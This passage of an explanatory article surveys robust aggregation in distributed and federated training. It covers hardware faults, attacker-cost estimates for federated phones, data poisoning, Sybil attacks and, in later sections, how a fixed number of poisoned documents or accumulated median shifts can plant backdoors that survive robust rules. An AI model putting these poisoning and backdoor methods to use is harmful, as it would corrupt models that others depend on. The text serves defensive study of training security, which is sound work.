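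The harm also depends on where the fault occurs. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *TrainSDC*, using two models of about a billion parameters or fewer. When a model was computing its output, the most dangerous faults were in the queries and keys, the vectors it compares to decide which earlier words are relevant. These faults caused lasting deviations in training. When the model was computing the gradient, the harm depended more on the exponents of the stored numbers than on the fault's location. Protecting the vulnerable parts slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%, much less than computing everything twice would.

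### Why accidents are milder than attacks

Errors from faulty chips aren't tailored to the current gradient or the aggregation rule, coordinated across chips, or deliberately kept small enough to look like honest results. Random errors also partly cancel out over many steps. Many of the damaging errors are easy to spot, like the parameters that jumped by ten million.

Accidental faults are also easier to catch by repeating a step, because an intermittent fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice. Repeatable faults are more troublesome, because a chip that always gets one calculation wrong may push the model in the same direction each time. Meta therefore runs the same piece of training on many servers and looks for any that end up with different parameters.

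An accident can corrupt a plain mean just as an attack can. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one faulty machine can ruin the update for all the others. Discarding invalid and extreme values would prevent this.

Robust aggregation doesn't fit the largest systems very well, though. In the design of Salpekar and colleagues, each copy of the model, or replica, is spread across thousands of GPUs, and the replicas add up their gradients. The "worker" in the theory is therefore a whole replica, and one bad GPU would make all of it Byzantine. If each replica had 5,000 GPUs, a system of 100,000 GPUs would have only 20 workers. To tolerate two Byzantine replicas, the trimmed mean would discard four of the 20 values for every parameter, which is a fifth of the computation. Faults can also occur after the gradients have been combined, while a GPU is updating its part of the model, and no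 aggregation rule can help with those.

Meta's design deals mainly with machines that stop. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that something fails every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes about ten minutes. Their system takes only the affected replica offline while the others continue, which raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. A replica that is catching up contributes a gradient of zero. The design protects against crash faults but not against a replica that sends a false gradient.

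It is unclear whether any frontier-scale run has used a robust aggregation rule. Meta's system uses a plain sum, and Google reports that it found corrupted steps in Gemini 2.5's training through replay and checksums.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

Federated learning needs robust rules more, because the server can't repeat a phone's training step. Google uses federated learning for its phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. But *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had greatly overestimated the danger. Studies of the leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of devices were malicious, and the leading defences were designed to tolerate up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

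Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and can send any vector, like a Byzantine worker. In data poisoning, the attacker can only change the training data, and the device then computes its update correctly. They estimate that a realistic attacker could compromise at most 0.01% of devices for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. For Gboard, that would still be 100,000 and one million phones, respectively.

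The argument is partly about cost. At $25 for a cheap phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could infect other people's phones instead, but would then have to avoid detection and keep up with frequent changes to the app. Anyone who managed this could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more phones, but would probably also control the server, which the theory assumes is honest.

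They then tested attacks at these levels against a server that used the plain mean. They used CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Purchase (shopping records).

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | 0.1% of devices, data poisoning | 0.01% of devices, model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

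These results don't contradict the theorem that the mean can't withstand a single malicious worker, although Shejwalkar and colleagues say they do. The theorem is about one round, and most rounds in such a system have no malicious worker. If the server picks 50 devices at random and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, it picks a malicious one in about one round in 200. Honest devices can repair much of the damage in the rounds between. The losses of nine or ten percentage points on two of the datasets are also not negligible for so few malicious devices.

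Simple defences prevented most of this damage. With 1% of devices malicious, robust rules usually lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Norm-bounding, which shortens any vector longer than a fixed limit τ and then takes the mean, did about as well as more complicated rules. If m of n vectors are false, they can move the result by at most 2τm/n, which is 0.04τ for one vector in 50. Norm-bounding is not (f, κ)-robust, because a false vector can move the result even when all the honest vectors are identical, but the movement is small when false vectors are rare.

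More demanding aggregation rules can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices holding different kinds of data, the mean and norm-bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the median, 81.1% for Bulyan and 46.9% for Krum.

### Replies and later measurements

The figures of 0.01% and 0.1% are estimates from surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of compromised phones. *XFED* (2026) argues that an attacker could reach a significant share of devices through malware, a widespread software flaw or a compromised software update. Such an attack would cost much less per phone than buying devices. It would also break the assumption that machines fail independently, since one compromised software update could affect every phone that installed it. In XFED's attack, each device generates its own false model update without needing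 to communicate with the others.

*BadSampler* (2024) accepts the estimates of Shejwalkar and colleagues and presents an attack meant to work within them. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) supports their conclusion in another application. It treats model poisoning by up to 1% of devices as practical, and finds that three attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, had little or no effect at that level.

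In a broader review, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks with image, text and tabular data while varying the devices' speed, connections and data. Attacks that had seemed consistently strong became unstable and depended much more on the dataset. They also question the usual assumption that attackers know all the honest vectors before choosing their own. An attacker who waited for the slowest honest phone would risk missing the server's deadline.

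Random selection of devices makes it difficult for an attacker to control a training round. For example, if the server picks ten of 100 devices each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of them to have at least four selected in 99% of rounds.

This argument doesn't apply to small groups of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together, all ten take part in each round, so one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely there because the organisations are bound by contracts and use professionally maintained software. That is a reason to expect few attacks, but it doesn't limit the damage from a successful one.

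Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list, only three include robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. They attribute this to the rules' complexity and the computation they require. Some platforms use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. This protects users' privacy but prevents the server from comparing individual updates, which most robust rules require it to do.

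### Honest machines with poisoned data

A worker that follows the protocol but uses false data can send a harmful gradient, and recomputing the gradient on the same data won't expose the fault. Several limits on robust training cover this case because their proofs use Byzantine workers with invented data.

Whether data poisoning is as powerful as sending false gradients depends on how freely the attacker can choose the data. In linear regression, a model with parameters θ predicts θ·x for an input x. If the correct answer is y and the loss is ½(θ·x − y)², the gradient is

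(θ·x − y)x

To make its worker send some vector g, an attacker can give the worker a single example with x = g and y = θ·g − 1. The bracket (θ·x − y) then equals 1, so the correctly computed gradient is g. An attacker who knows the current model and can change the data in every round can therefore produce any gradient.

Restrictions on the data weaken data poisoning. Pixels have a limited range, a label has to be one of a few classes, and the attacker may have to choose its data before training starts. The model can also limit the possible gradients. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no data can make it 1,000, though a worker that lies about its gradient can report 1,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how much data each device may contribute was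 an effective defence.

Bareilles and colleagues cite work by Farhadkhani and co-authors (2022) and Bouaziz and co-authors (2025) that suggests the two kinds of attack are equivalent in more general settings. They conclude that robust aggregation is relevant beyond distributed training, because poisoned data can also affect a model trained on one machine.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

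An attacker who poisons training text may not have to do more work as the system grows, although limits such as f < n/2 suggest otherwise. Bareilles and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough to attack language models of any size.

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to succeed, regardless of the dataset's size. They make up 0.025% of a dataset of one million documents and 0.000025% of a dataset of one billion. A developer who kept the poisoned fraction below one in a million would be safe with the smaller dataset but not with the larger one, which could still contain hundreds of poisoned documents. Any fixed limit on the fraction would fail for a large enough dataset, and adding clean data would not weaken the attack.

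The number of Byzantine workers, f, may not be the relevant quantity when the training data is poisoned. Developers usually shuffle a dataset before dividing it among the machines. If 250 poisoned documents end up on 200 different machines, all those machines are honest and f is zero. Their gradients contain a little poison and otherwise look normal. A robust rule's output stays close to the honest average, as intended, but that average already includes the effect of the poison.

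In federated learning, the data stay on each device, so if all the poisoned documents are on a few phones, the server can at least treat those phones as Byzantine. In a data centre, a robust rule would have to compare individual documents instead of machines, and it would have trouble distinguishing a poisoned document from a legitimate one on a rare subject.

### Why backdoors can survive robust aggregation

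The usual guarantees for robust training offer little protection against backdoors, because they concern the average loss on honest workers' data, while a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, such as a rare phrase. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and the wrong response adds 10 to the loss on that input, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Training can therefore meet these guarantees and still leave the backdoor in place.

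Honest workers may also fail to correct the change. Suppose one parameter affects only the response to the trigger. Honest workers have no examples that contain the trigger, so their gradients for this parameter are noise around zero, with standard deviation σ. If ten of 100 workers are malicious and all report a very large value, the median moves by about 0.14σ. This is about the size of the median's ordinary random error, so the shift doesn't stand out in a single round. But after 100 rounds the malicious shifts add up to about 14σ, while the random errors add up to about 1.3σ.

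Real parameters affect many inputs at once, and honest gradients will counteract a change that makes ordinary responses worse. The attacker therefore looks for changes that have little effect on ordinary responses. According to Bareilles and colleagues, harmful changes are difficult to recognise because neural networks have so many parameters and respond to them in such complicated ways. The backdoors in *A Little Is Enough* exploited this and got past three robust rules.

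Removing every unusual update would again deprive honest minorities of influence. For example, a phone sends an unusual update if its owner often types a rare surname, but also if an attacker is using it to plant a backdoor triggered by that surname.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their reassuring results don't settle this question. Chen, Zhao and colleagues included backdoors, and note that many of these attacks assume that malicious devices take part in several rounds in a row. If a server picks each device with a probability of 10%, the chance that it picks a particular device five times in a row is 0.001%. Honest updates may weaken the backdoor between the rounds in which malicious devices take part, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring how long it lasts as well as how well it works in the final round. Random selection gives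 no such protection in a data centre, where poisoned documents can be part of the training data from the start.

### One attacker with many identities

The limits on f offer little protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person registers as many fake workers as they need. With 100 honest workers and a trusted server, 100 fake ones are enough to defeat every aggregation rule. Without a server or signatures, 50 are enough, since they make up a third of the total.

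Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies can already stop an attacker from running millions of fake accounts. They say that a provider who can't should fix that before using federated learning at all. Their low estimates therefore apply only to services that control who can join.

Fake workers are at a disadvantage because they hold no real data. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes an attacker who breaks into a few real devices and uses their data to train a model that generates similar examples. Each fake worker receives its own generated data, because copying the stolen data would make the false updates too similar, and therefore less effective and easier to detect. An attacker with few real devices could thus imitate a much larger group.

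The most direct remedy is to check who joins. Hospitals that sign a contract know one another, and a phone service can require proof that each worker is a genuine device running unmodified software. Touat and colleagues assume a fixed set of machines whose public keys everyone can verify in their design for training without a server. Keys alone don't prevent a Sybil attack, because anyone can generate thousands of them. Whoever approves the keys has to make sure no party gets too many, so the system still depends on a trusted authority at the start.

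An open project can instead make each identity expensive by requiring a deposit or a certain amount of useful work. Covenant-72B's hardware requirements similarly made it expensive to run many separate workers.

Another option is to count a scarce resource instead of identities. Bitcoin gives participants influence in proportion to their computing power, so dividing one computer among 1,000 accounts gains nothing. If a training system's aggregation rule weighted workers by their computing power or deposits, f/n would become the attacker's share of the total, and the theory's limits could then apply to that share. A rich attacker could still buy a majority, but would have to pay for the computing power or deposits needed.
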